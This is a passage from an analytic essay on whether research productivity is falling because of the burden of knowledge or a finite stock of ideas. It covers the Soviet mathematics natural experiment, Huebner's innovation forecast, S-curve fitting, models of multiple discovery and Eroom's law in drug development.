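Many of these trends could have causes other than the accumulation of knowledge, such as cheaper communication. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) therefore uses the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had led the world in some subfields, including partial differential equations, but their government had restricted travel and foreign publication. Around 1990, a large body of unfamiliar results suddenly reached mathematicians elsewhere, and some subfields received much more of it than others.

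Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields where Soviet work was strongest with the three where it was weakest, over the 20 years before and after 1990, leaving out papers with Soviet authors. Average team size rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the first group and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the second. After adjustments, the extra increase in the first group was 8 per cent. The gap in team size had been stable before 1990. It then widened slowly, and the widening became statistically significant after about eight years. Authors in the first group also cited more Soviet work, and their range of topics shrank by 7 per cent relative to the second group.

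Competition for jobs might have had the same effect. Borjas and Doran found in an earlier study that Americans whose research overlapped with that of Soviet immigrants became less productive after the influx. But Agrawal and colleagues saw the same growth in teams in Japanese journals, even though Japan received few Soviet mathematicians.

This is good causal evidence for the burden of knowledge, but the effect is modest. Teams grew by 23 per cent even in the Soviet-poor subfields, so most of the growth had other causes, possibly including the ordinary accumulation of knowledge. The study also measures how mathematicians organised their work, not how much they discovered. New knowledge can also help researchers. The mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before a Soviet colleague told him about a body of work on it.

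### Are researchers still becoming narrower?

More recent data fit the model less well. Borjas and Doran found that early-career mathematicians stopped becoming narrower around 1990. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) studied 47,959 articles from six fields and estimated that teams grew by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Individual papers became slightly more focused, but established authors' range of topics didn't clearly narrow and may have widened a little.

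In Jones's model, teams grow because their members become narrower, so this growth seems to need another cause. Publication records may overstate what people know. For example, a mathematician who supplies a proof for a physics paper appears to have worked in physics. But Borjas and Doran found that some people who enter a field through joint work later publish in it alone.

The burden may also depend on how many people are doing research now. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who split their time between making advances and absorbing those of others. In the model, researchers in a larger community have more to absorb, so the speed of progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling when that number quadruples.

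That corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Erdil and colleagues put β at about 3.7 times λ, so β would be about 1.9 instead of 3.7, and ideas would be getting harder to find much more slowly than the usual estimate implies.

### Objections to the burden hypothesis

Jones allows that knowledge does not always accumulate, since a new theory can replace an old one or reduce many facts to a few principles. While physicists were developing quantum mechanics, between 1900 and the late 1920s, the ages at which they earned their PhDs and did their Nobel-winning work fell. Both ages kept rising in other fields, and they rose again in physics once the theory was established. A new theory can therefore reduce how much researchers have to learn, but in this case the effect was temporary.

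The physics result doesn't fit easily with the patent data. In Jones's model, people in shallower fields broaden their expertise instead of finishing their training sooner, yet the young physicists did finish sooner. Perhaps the revolution happened too quickly for people to even out the difference between fields by moving. Either way, age is a less reliable measure of the burden than it first appears.

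Researchers can also use knowledge without learning it, as a biologist does with a microscope that somebody else designed. Such tools must reduce the burden, but researchers still need to know which questions are open.

Training might instead have lengthened because universities demand more qualifications when more people apply, and because funders favour established scientists. These pressures probably matter in universities, but they explain the patent data poorly. Inventors don't need a degree or a grant to file a patent, and nearly all the inventors whose ages Jones found had received at least one patent that they had not assigned to an employer.

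The world wars offer some evidence that training matters. The wars interrupted the education of many future laureates and great inventors, who then finished their degrees late and did their best work late. These researchers evidently couldn't skip the training, but this doesn't show that the amount of training needed has grown.

People can also move to young fields, where there is less to learn. Many internet businesses of the 1990s, for example, required little technical training at first. Jones found signs of such moves in the Nobel data. The age at prize-winning work rose by 5.8 years per century overall, but by 7.8 years after adjusting for field and country of birth, which suggests that such moves offset about a quarter of the increase.

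Inexperience may even help. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with more first-time authors tend to publish more disruptive papers, whatever their size. However, this finding relies on the disputed disruption index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) calls for researchers to reconsider how they interpret the index, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects it as a measure of innovation.

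### Other human limits

Limited working memory could produce a similar pattern in the data. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so designing a chip with thousands of interacting parts may take a large team, however well trained its members are. Having less time for research would also lower research productivity. If scientists spend more of the week on grant applications, they discover less for the same salary, even if ideas are no harder to find.

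The scientific workforce has also aged. Nintil's *Age and science* quotes a study that attributes 13 per cent of the rise in scientists' average age to the ageing of the workforce as a whole. The study projected that the average would rise to 2.3 years above its 2008 level if people continued to enter and leave science at the same rates. *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (2025) reports that authors in three leading economics journals have grown older almost steadily since the 1960s. If older researchers favour familiar ideas, their field can slow down long before new ideas run out.

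Gatekeeping could have the same effect. Jones warns that grant panels and patent examiners with narrow expertise may judge broad ideas badly. Researchers would then have a reason to propose narrow projects, and their publications would make them look more specialised than they are.

### Researchers that can be copied

AI systems need not share most of these limits. Developers train a model once and can then run many copies, each with everything the original learned. The same model can learn chemistry, medicine and statistics. Jones wrote in 2005 that physiology probably limits how fast one generation can teach the next, but those limits don't apply to copying a trained model.

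In the model, an AI researcher that covered the whole circle of knowledge would bring a one-off gain in productivity. If a human expert covers a tenth of the circle and η is 1, the AI researcher would be ten times as productive as the human. Its breadth also would not shrink as technology advanced, so the sη term would disappear and β would fall to 1 − χ.

Ideas could still get harder to find without the burden. In the rough calculation above, breadth fell to a third while TFP tripled, so the burden accounts for about 1 of β's 3.4. With β at 2.4, each doubling of technology would lower research productivity about 5-fold instead of 11-fold. If the burden was never important, β would stay at 3.4, and AI labour would add research effort without changing how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find.

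Copying may not remove the burden entirely. Models have to learn about discoveries made after their training, and they can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Copies may also tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ, and *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) provides some evidence of this tendency. A million copies would also have to absorb a great many of one another's results, unless they could share what they learn directly.

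Faster thinking also doesn't make experiments run faster. Suppose a project takes 6 months of analysis and 18 months of experiments. If an AI system does the analysis instantly, the project still takes 18 months, so research speeds up by only a third. Better analysis might make some experiments unnecessary. AI researchers could also run many projects at once, but they would need laboratories, data and computing power for all of them.

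The explanations make different predictions about research productivity once AI systems do much of the research. The table assumes economists measure effort by the amount of research work done. If they kept dividing spending by human wages, cheap AI labour would hardly count as effort, and research productivity could appear to rise sharply under almost any explanation.

| Main cause of the decline | Research productivity once AI systems do much of the work |
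|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | Jumps, especially in deep fields, then falls more slowly as technology advances |
| Working memory or lost hours | Jumps, especially on complicated problems or where paperwork took up much of the week |
| Ageing and gatekeeping | Changes little while the same people choose projects and judge results |
| Unlimited ideas that get harder to find | Falls as steeply as before with each doubling of technology, though more effort speeds up progress |
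| Finite stock of ideas | Falls towards zero as discoveries run out, and does so sooner than with human researchers alone |
| Slow or costly experiments | Falls where AI labour outgrows the supply of experiments, but holds up in mathematics |

Nee and colleagues found no systematic break in their trends after 2022, when generative AI became widely available. But their data end in 2025 and describe the breadth of published research, not its productivity.

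Comparing fields would test the burden hypothesis better than looking for a jump in productivity, which might happen simply because AI systems are better than people at research. Pure mathematics is a good place to start because nobody has to wait for an experiment. If AI systems outperform people by a wider margin in old subfields with long reading lists than in young ones with little to read, the burden was probably holding human mathematicians back. If the margin is the same in both, the burden probably wasn't the main problem.

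## Has anyone managed to predict the end of discovery from past trends?

Nobody has so far. Since the 1890s, several well-known scientists and writers have announced that nearly all the great discoveries had been made, but important discoveries have continued. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, made the most explicit forecast in 2005, when he calculated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its limit.

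### Huebner's bell curve

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) calculated a "rate of innovation" from 7,198 important events since the Dark Ages, taken from Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's reference book on the history of science and technology. The rate is the number of events in each year divided by the world's population.

Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, or only a very distant one, this rate should grow exponentially, because each new technology gives people more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should peak about halfway there and then fall towards zero, tracing out a bell curve. He adjusted the curve for population, on the assumption that more people would make the bell higher and narrower. Fitted to the years from 1453 to 2003, his formula is

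r = 15.11 × P^0.308 × e^(−z), with z = 0.0000173 × [P^0.308 × (t − 1832)]²,

where r is the number of developments a year per billion people, P is the world's population in billions and t is the year. With a constant population, this would be an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. Population growth moves the peak to 1873.

Multiplying r by P gives the number of developments each year, and adding these up over all past and future years gives the total that people will ever make. Huebner called this total the economic limit of technology. It excludes things that are possible but not worth doing, such as digging a canal across the United States. He estimated that the world was 85 per cent of the way to the limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. By his formula, about 1,300 important developments were left.

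Huebner also offered a different interpretation, in which the human brain limits the rate of innovation. On this view, people now receive far more information than they can process, so giving them more doesn't make them more inventive. He listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might then raise the rate again. This interpretation is close to the burden-of-knowledge hypothesis, and it leaves open how much remains to be discovered.

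The main flaw in the argument is that Huebner considered only two possibilities, exponential growth in the rate and a bell curve. The falling rate is evidence against exponential growth, but the rate per person can also fall forever if ideas are unlimited and get harder to find. The area under a bell curve is always finite, so his method was certain to produce a limit. If the world instead keeps making 35 important developments a year, which is about what his formula gives for 2003, the rate per person will fall for as long as the population grows, but the total will pass Huebner's limit around 2041 and keep rising.

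### The choice of denominator

Most of the recent decline in Huebner's rate comes from population growth. By his formula, the number of important developments stayed between 33 and 41 a year from 1950 to 2003, while the world's population grew about two and a half times.

Much of that growth was in poor countries, where few people had the chance to do research. Suppose that 400 million people in rich countries make 20 important developments a year, and 1 billion people in poor countries make none. The world rate is about 14 developments a year per billion people. Later, the rich countries have 1 billion people, who make 50 developments a year, and the poor countries have 5 billion, who still make none. The world rate has dropped to about 8, although nobody has become less inventive. Modis (2005) discussed a version of this point in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, which is that innovators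 are a shrinking share of the world's population.

Huebner thought dividing by population was a conservative choice. World income per person grew 2.55 times as much as population during the twentieth century, so dividing by income would have produced an even steeper decline. Dividing by the number of researchers would probably do the same, but that would only reproduce the fall in research productivity, which doesn't reveal a limit either.

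Huebner also recognised the problem with poor countries, so he looked at patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, a rate that peaked in 1916. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), it had halved by 1985 and was back to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999, and John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, pointed out that newer data put it at 95 per cent. By the late 2010s it was well above the old peak. More patents do not necessarily mean more inventions, but Huebner had presented the patent data as further evidence that a limit was near, and the data no longer show a decline.

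### What do event lists miss?

Event lists depend on what historians notice. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), a *New Scientist* article, collected replies to Huebner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list arbitrary. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and noted that only some of them had grown exponentially. Smart argued that progress is increasingly hard to see, for example in the software that helps design and build a car. Huebner replied that a development that historians of technology don't notice is probably minor.

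One weakness of that reply is that historians can't judge recent events as well as old ones. Huebner's data run to 2003 and the book came out in 2004, which left hardly any time to see which recent inventions would matter. Space was also limited, and if a book covers recent decades about equally, the rate per person will fall whenever the population grows. On the other hand, the standard for including recent events was sometimes low. The list counts 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, and Huebner argued that leaving out such minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

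Other lists give mixed support. The notes *Scientific stagnation* report that Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a survey of great achievements, also found that science was most productive per head in the late 1800s. Murray reduced the problem of hindsight by covering only work done before 1950 and using only reference books written after that year. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to identify 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia. It found that innovations per head had stagnated in Britain since the nineteenth century and declined in Germany and France after the Second World War, but had risen in the United States for two centuries. A worldwide shortage of discoveries would not by itself explain such different paths, though the American figures could hide a shortage if a growing share of Americans worked in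 research.

Huebner's formula also implied that in 2024 the rate would fall below 3 developments a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. That rate would still produce about 24 developments a year in a population of about 8 billion, compared with about one a year among the few hundred million people of the Dark Ages. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages, and wrote in the paper that he did not intend to predict exact dates.

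Nobody can check the forecast properly yet. The Bunch and Hellemans list is too old, and Buera and colleagues stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not have caught up with later innovations. But we can judge a looser claim that Huebner made to Adler. He compared technology to a tree and said people had probably found most of the major branches and were now filling in twigs and leaves. Generative AI seems too important to count as a twig. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, even the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who also expects change to slow down, counts it as a milestone comparable to the Internet (Modis, 2025).

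### Why early data rarely reveal a ceiling

Modis told Adler in 2005 that there was as much change ahead as behind. That would put technology at about 50 per cent of its limit, rather than 85. He based his estimate on fitting an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Forecasters like these curves because they often fit past data very well.

A ceiling is hard to predict from early data because many different curves fit that data equally well. The table shows two S-curves with different ceilings and an exponential curve with none.

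| Year | Ceiling at 100 | Ceiling at 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| 30 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 30.4 |
| 60 | 89 | 150 | 444 |

For the first 30 years the curves stay within about 6 per cent of each other, so measurement errors of that size would make them impossible to tell apart. In year 60 the highest is five times the lowest. Until the first curve reaches its midpoint of 50 in year 39, its growth depends mostly on how fast it compounds and only slightly on its ceiling.

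*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an even worse case for prediction, a curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Even perfect measurements taken before the slowdown would contain no information about where the ceiling is.

They also ran a simulation with five noisy measurements taken before the midpoint of an S-curve whose ceiling was 1. Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These results look better than they are, because they had assumed from the start that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, so the best guess without any data would have been 1.

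Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, is more optimistic about curve fitting, but only under certain conditions. He reports that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A forecaster can use this result only if they already know that the process follows this kind of S-curve and is about halfway through. Modis also warns that fitting programs tend to place the ceiling too low. His own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low after ten years.

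Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis's estimates of technological change fit this pattern. He treats major milestones in history as equally important and assumes that a milestone added more complexity if the next one followed sooner. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) shows a curve, fitted to 27 milestones, that had reached 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990. His earlier work had predicted the next milestone for around 2033, but he says it arrived in 2023 with AI. His 2025 paper, which uses a different list of milestones, puts the midpoint, where change peaks, at about the present instead of 1990, and the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

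Huebner's fit avoids this problem if technology is well past its midpoint, because data from after the midpoint do reveal the ceiling. But that depends on the 1873 peak reflecting a change in technology itself, rather than resulting from the division by world population.

### Earlier claims that discovery was nearly complete

Scientists made similar claims from their knowledge of a field long before anyone fitted curves. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, a July 1894 address, the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". He quoted an unnamed physicist who expected future truths to be found in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and the discoveries of radioactivity and the electron soon followed.

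Michelson had begun by cautioning that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store. But in a 1903 book, after all three discoveries, he wrote more definitely that the "more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science have all been discovered". In *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson*, Millikan (1938) recalled that the remark about decimals was someone else's, probably Lord Kelvin's, and that Michelson later reproached himself bitterly for repeating it.

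Michelson was right that precise measurement would lead to discoveries. One of his examples was argon, which Lord Rayleigh found through a tiny discrepancy in the weight of nitrogen. But Michelson was wrong to expect such discrepancies to add to the known laws without overturning any. His own precise experiment with Edward Morley in 1887 had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and relativity later did away with the ether.

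In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that scientific progress was nearing its end, and used his own field as a leading example. Biologists had already found the structure of DNA and worked out the genetic code, and he was right that these results would last. But within a decade researchers had learned to splice genes and read DNA sequences, which opened up many new areas of biology.

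The science journalist John Horgan made a broader case in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that scientists can discover evolution or quantum mechanics only once, and that later work will mostly fill in details. Two years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which almost nobody had expected. Still, Horgan's prediction has held up better than Michelson's. Two of the most celebrated results in physics since then, the detection of the Higgs boson and of gravitational waves, confirmed theories from 1964 and 1916.

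In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a book about living standards, the economist Robert Gordon argued that the inventions behind rapid growth between 1870 and 1970, such as electric light and indoor plumbing, changed daily life in ways that can't happen twice. He was right that measured growth had slowed. But he forecast slow growth, not the end of discovery, and accepting his history doesn't require believing that future inventions will be minor.

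### How much should the failed forecasts count?

These failures are weaker evidence against a ceiling than they seem, because a forecast that sets the date too early fails even if an end is coming. Suppose that in 1894 someone thought it equally likely that discovery would end in 1950, end in 2100 or never end. We can now rule out 1950, which raises the chance of each other possibility from one third to one half. The chance of an eventual end has therefore fallen, but only from two thirds to one half.

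The record of past forecasts is better evidence about the forecasting methods than about whether a ceiling exists. Michelson, Stent and Horgan knew which big questions their contemporaries had answered, but they could not list the questions nobody had yet thought to ask. Another forecast made the same way deserves little weight, even if there is a ceiling.

Oil is a useful comparison because the supply is certainly finite. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe how later forecasters kept predicting that world production was about to peak, while it kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and were right that there was a limit, but they got the date wrong.

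US oil production peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had predicted, and fell for most of the next four decades, so his forecast seemed right. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 production was above the old peak. The long decline had not shown that the limit was near.

### Running out or getting more expensive?

Bloom and colleagues make the same comparison in a VoxEU column about their work on research productivity. They complain that optimists and pessimists argue about how much "oil" is left in the ground instead of how much it costs to extract and how much people are willing to pay for it. Geologists repeatedly forecast peak oil and were surprised by new sources, though these cost more to exploit. Bloom and colleagues likewise expect innovation to continue but to become more expensive.

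But the comparison also shows that a supply can stop being worth using long before it runs out. Companies leave oil in the ground when extracting it costs more than it will sell for, and people could abandon research for the same reason, as in Evenson and Kislev's search model. That would be an economic limit in Huebner's sense, though it might not be permanent. Bloom and colleagues accept that researchers may be in an unusually hard period that will soon end, perhaps with the help of AI, but they consider history a safer guide.

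The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had developed a similar view in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He held that nature is inexhaustible, so there will always be important discoveries to make. But scientists first make the discoveries their instruments can reach, and then need higher energies, more extreme temperatures or finer measurements to make more. He thought the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of total research effort, as slowly as the number of record-breaking results grows in a random search.

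Suppose scientists make ten major discoveries each time the total research done so far grows tenfold. If effort stays constant and they make ten between year 1 and year 10, the next ten take 90 years and the ten after those take 900. On Rescher's view, science therefore slows once budgets stop growing, but it never ends.

In many fields, economists have measured the rising cost of progress that Rescher describes, but no measurement shows that nature is inexhaustible, as he also claims. Costs could rise in the same way even if only ten major discoveries were left.

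## Which observations would separate a finite stock from rising search costs?

The most useful observation is how much discovery speeds up after researchers get a better instrument or theory. It should speed up much more in a field with plenty left to discover than in one that has nearly run out. Rising costs do little to distinguish the two cases, because we would expect them in both.

A finite stock of discoveries that people have barely touched would look the same as an endless one. It is therefore more useful to compare the hypothesis that few useful discoveries remain ("depletion") with the hypothesis that many remain but each takes more effort to find ("harder search").

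### How much can a decline tell us?

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Bayes' rule says by how much:

new odds of depletion = old odds × (chance of the observation under depletion ÷ its chance under costly search).

Suppose someone gives depletion a 20 per cent chance and then learns that research productivity has fallen. If the chance of a fall was 95 per cent under depletion and 90 per cent under rising search costs, the odds of depletion grow by a factor of only 1.06, which raises its probability from 20 to 21 per cent.

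Suppose a powerful new instrument has an 80 per cent chance of failing to restore productivity under depletion and a 30 per cent chance under rising search costs. If it fails, the probability of depletion rises from 21 to 41 per cent. If it works, the probability falls to 7 per cent. Measuring the original decline in twenty more industries would change the probability much less, because we would expect those declines under both hypotheses and they probably share causes.

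The table lists five observations on which the hypotheses differ.

| Observation | If few discoveries remain | If many remain but cost more to find |
|---|---|---|
| A new instrument or theory arrives | Productivity recovers briefly or not at all | Productivity recovers, perhaps for decades |
| A new field opens | It starts out less productive than earlier fields did | It starts out about as productive as they did |
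| Outsiders or new kinds of searcher try | They mostly fail or repeat known results | They find things that insiders missed |
| Researchers measure the size of improvements | Improvements shrink towards nothing | Improvements may shrink, but need not |
| Researchers discover the same thing independently | This becomes more common as more people search | This stays rare, unless everyone searches in the same place |

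The row on new fields matters because individual fields clearly can run out. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Crawford points out that people also open new ones, such as computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first. Crawford adds that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, but growth accelerated over most of that time because people got better at finding them.

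That is a good reply to anyone who infers a general limit from declining productivity in one field. It doesn't show that new fields will keep appearing or be as rich as the old ones, and economy-wide research productivity has fallen even with the new fields included.

### What happens as a catalogue fills up?

Some kinds of discovery have a known or nearly known end, so we can check what the approach to it looked like. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, treat discovery as collecting a set of coupons. If there are M equally common items and nobody has found any yet, the expected share found after T searches is

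1 − (1 − 1/M)^T.

If there are 100 items to find, the first 100 searches find about 63 of them, the next 100 find 23 and the next 100 find 8 or 9. With steady effort, progress is therefore fastest at the start. Many real catalogues grew slowly at first and then sped up, which the model can reproduce only if effort increases or tools improve.

The model is also a small argument for unusual searchers. When an explorer already knows the common items, a less accurate instrument can speed up discovery because its mistakes turn up rare ones. But Vempaty and colleagues showed this in simulations with only four items.

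Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, gives the major organs of the human body as an example of a finite set that has been fully discovered. Ivar Sandström found the last one, the parathyroid gland, in 1880. The list may still be incomplete, since in 2020 Dutch doctors using a newer type of scan reported a pair of salivary glands behind the nose. Anatomists dispute whether these count as a new organ.

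Arbesman's own data cover minor planets (mostly asteroids), mammals and chemical elements. He used size as a stand-in for ease of discovery, reasoning that large asteroids and animals are easier to spot and that heavy elements are rarer and less stable. For all three, he fitted a curve in which ease of discovery falls by a constant percentage each year.

| Catalogue | Period | Measure of ease | Time for ease to halve | Variation the curve explains | Pace of discovery |
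|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | Average diameter | 28 years | 93% | Roughly exponential growth |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | Average body weight | 27 years | 31% | About 250 a decade |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 93 years | 35% | About 4 a decade |

According to the fitted curve, the average diameter of newly discovered asteroids fell by a factor of about 170 over two centuries. Yet astronomers found more and more of them, and the count may have been only starting to level off when Arbesman wrote. Throughout that period, the shrinking size of new finds did not mean that the search was nearly over.

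New instruments let astronomers find more asteroids. Astronomers began finding them on photographic plates in the 1890s, and a century later automated surveys with digital cameras replaced the plates. In June 2025 the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile announced that it had found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of its first images.

Astronomers have already found more than 95 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, even as the total number of asteroid discoveries has risen rapidly. Inventions could follow the same pattern, with nearly all the important ones already made while the total keeps growing.

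If a new method revives discovery, that is evidence that more discoveries remain, but it can't show that their number is unlimited. Humphry Davy used electric current to isolate six metals in 1807 and 1808, including sodium and potassium. Around 1860, chemists discovered caesium and rubidium with spectroscopes, which identify elements by the light they give off. Both methods revived the search for elements, even though only about 90 occur naturally.

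After chemists had found nearly all the natural elements, physicists used reactors and particle accelerators to make new ones. *Big and Small* (2010) describes this kind of change as one of the outcomes that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price expected when a field's growth hits a ceiling. The field may reorganise around a new technology and start growing again, or it may die out. Even so, new elements now come slowly. Physicists announced tennessine in 2010 and were still trying to make element 119 or 120 fifteen years later.

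Size is also a crude proxy for difficulty, as *Eurekometrics*, by Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis, notes. Most mammals are small, so the average size of newly described species would tend to fall once naturalists had described the elephants and bears. For elements, atomic weight runs only from 1 to about 294, so the measure can't keep falling by a constant percentage. In any case, a curve that falls by a constant percentage never reaches zero, so it can't give an end date.

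Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements in 1913 let chemists count the gaps in the periodic table, so they knew how many natural elements were still undiscovered. There is no comparable table of possible inventions, so we can't count the remaining ones in this way.

### Can rediscovery reveal how much is left?

Without such a table, we might estimate the size of the pool from how often people discover the same thing independently. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of the 1,000 apples on a tree. If they choose at random, the chance that exactly k people grab a given apple is close to

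e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!,

where λ is the number of people per apple. This is the Poisson distribution. With λ at 1, nobody touches 368 apples, one person grabs each of another 368, and two or more people grab each of the remaining 264.

Price compared this model with a list of 261 multiple discoveries that the sociologist Robert Merton had compiled. The model predicts 184 pairs, 61 triples, 15 quadruples and 4 larger groups. Merton's list has 179, 51, 17 and 14.

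The match is less impressive than it looks because Merton's list contained no discoveries that only one person made, so Price could choose the number of available discoveries to fit the data. The list also has more discoveries made independently by many people than the model predicts, which suggests that some discoveries are easier to notice than others.

If the model were right, the share of discoveries with more than one finder would tell us how full the tree is.

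| People per apple (λ) | Apples nobody has found | Found apples with two or more finders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

Real rates of rediscovery vary enormously. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure them and settles on 2 to 3 per cent for scientific papers. In one of the better studies, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used confidential submissions to a database of protein structures and found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. US patent disputes imply a rate of only 0.02 per cent.

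The figure is much higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked at about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one inventor made a plausible attempt at 105 of them, and more than one succeeded or nearly succeeded at 72.

In Price's model, the figure for papers implies that about 95 per cent of the apples are still on the tree. Potter's count of successes implies about 41 per cent and his broader count of attempts about 24 per cent, so the three figures can't all describe the same pool.

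Much of the gap comes from differences in how many people work on each problem. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Important problems attract many researchers, so a list of important inventions will contain many multiples (inventions made independently by more than one person or team) however much remains to be found.

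People also stop looking once they hear that someone has succeeded. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton, 2011) presents a model by the computer scientist Ken Regan that accounts for this. Regan counts a second proof as independent if it comes within a year of the first, and assumes that famous problems stay open for about 25 years and that proofs arrive at random at a constant rate. About 1 theorem in 25 would then have two independent provers. Lipton thought the true share was higher in the fields he knew best.

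A comment on the post, apparently by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, explains why it could be. An unsolved problem can get easier even before a genius comes along, because other results supply new tools that turn it from hopeless to reasonable for everybody at once. The comment's example is the Poincaré conjecture, which became much more approachable after Richard Hamilton's work, though only one person went on to prove it.

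Inventors' efforts are correlated in the same way. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, points out that changes in demand and newly available materials can lead several teams to the same invention. Suppose a tree has 10,000 apples but people can reach only 100 of them. If 100 people each find one of those 100 at random, they will find about 63 different apples, and 42 per cent of those will have two or more finders. Price's model would imply that 37 per cent of the tree's apples are left, but the true figure is over 99 per cent.

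Ecologists have a related problem when they estimate how many species nobody has seen. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) uses a Poisson model in which sightings of different species are independent. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) allows for observations that arrive in groups. In phone records, for example, calls are more plausibly independent of each other than the two people on a call are. A similar correction for research would require knowing which scientists share teachers, tools and reading lists.

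Changes in the frequency of multiples (inventions made independently by more than one person) are more informative than the frequency itself. If the pool of possible inventions were fixed and the number of inventors kept growing, multiples should have become more common. Potter found no clear trend between 1800 and 1970, and multiple successes may even have become rarer in the twentieth century. This counts somewhat against depletion, but faster communication could have hidden a rise by giving rivals less time to finish before they heard of the first success.

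Groups that can't communicate would provide a better test. If two isolated communities search at random and each makes 1,000 discoveries, 100 shared discoveries would suggest that each has found about a tenth of the pool. The pool would then hold about 10,000. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Wars have separated scientists in roughly this way. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy describes evidence that the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. That suggests scientists had many different directions to pursue. It doesn't show that the two sides' important discoveries differed, since scientists on both sides may have worked on the same major problems.

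### Why did new drugs become so expensive?

Drug discovery is the hardest case for the view that better instruments will restore productivity. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and three co-authors (2012) calculated that the number of new US drugs per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

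The tools improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and colleagues estimated that new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Such a failure would roughly double the probability of depletion under the made-up numbers above.

But they doubted that drug companies had simply made the easiest discoveries already. By their account, companies were adding only four or five new drug targets (the molecules in the body that drugs act on) a year, and at that rate the estimated supply would last many decades. These estimates are uncertain, because a molecule that a drug can reach may have no useful effect on a disease.

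They proposed four main causes instead. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Old drugs stay on the market and become cheap, so a new cholesterol drug has to beat very good existing ones, much as a new song would have to beat the whole Beatles catalogue if people never tired of it. Trials also become more expensive, because detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many patients.

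The other causes are regulators who tolerate less and less risk, companies that add staff and projects without much return, and a preference for screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target rather than testing fewer in whole animals and patients.

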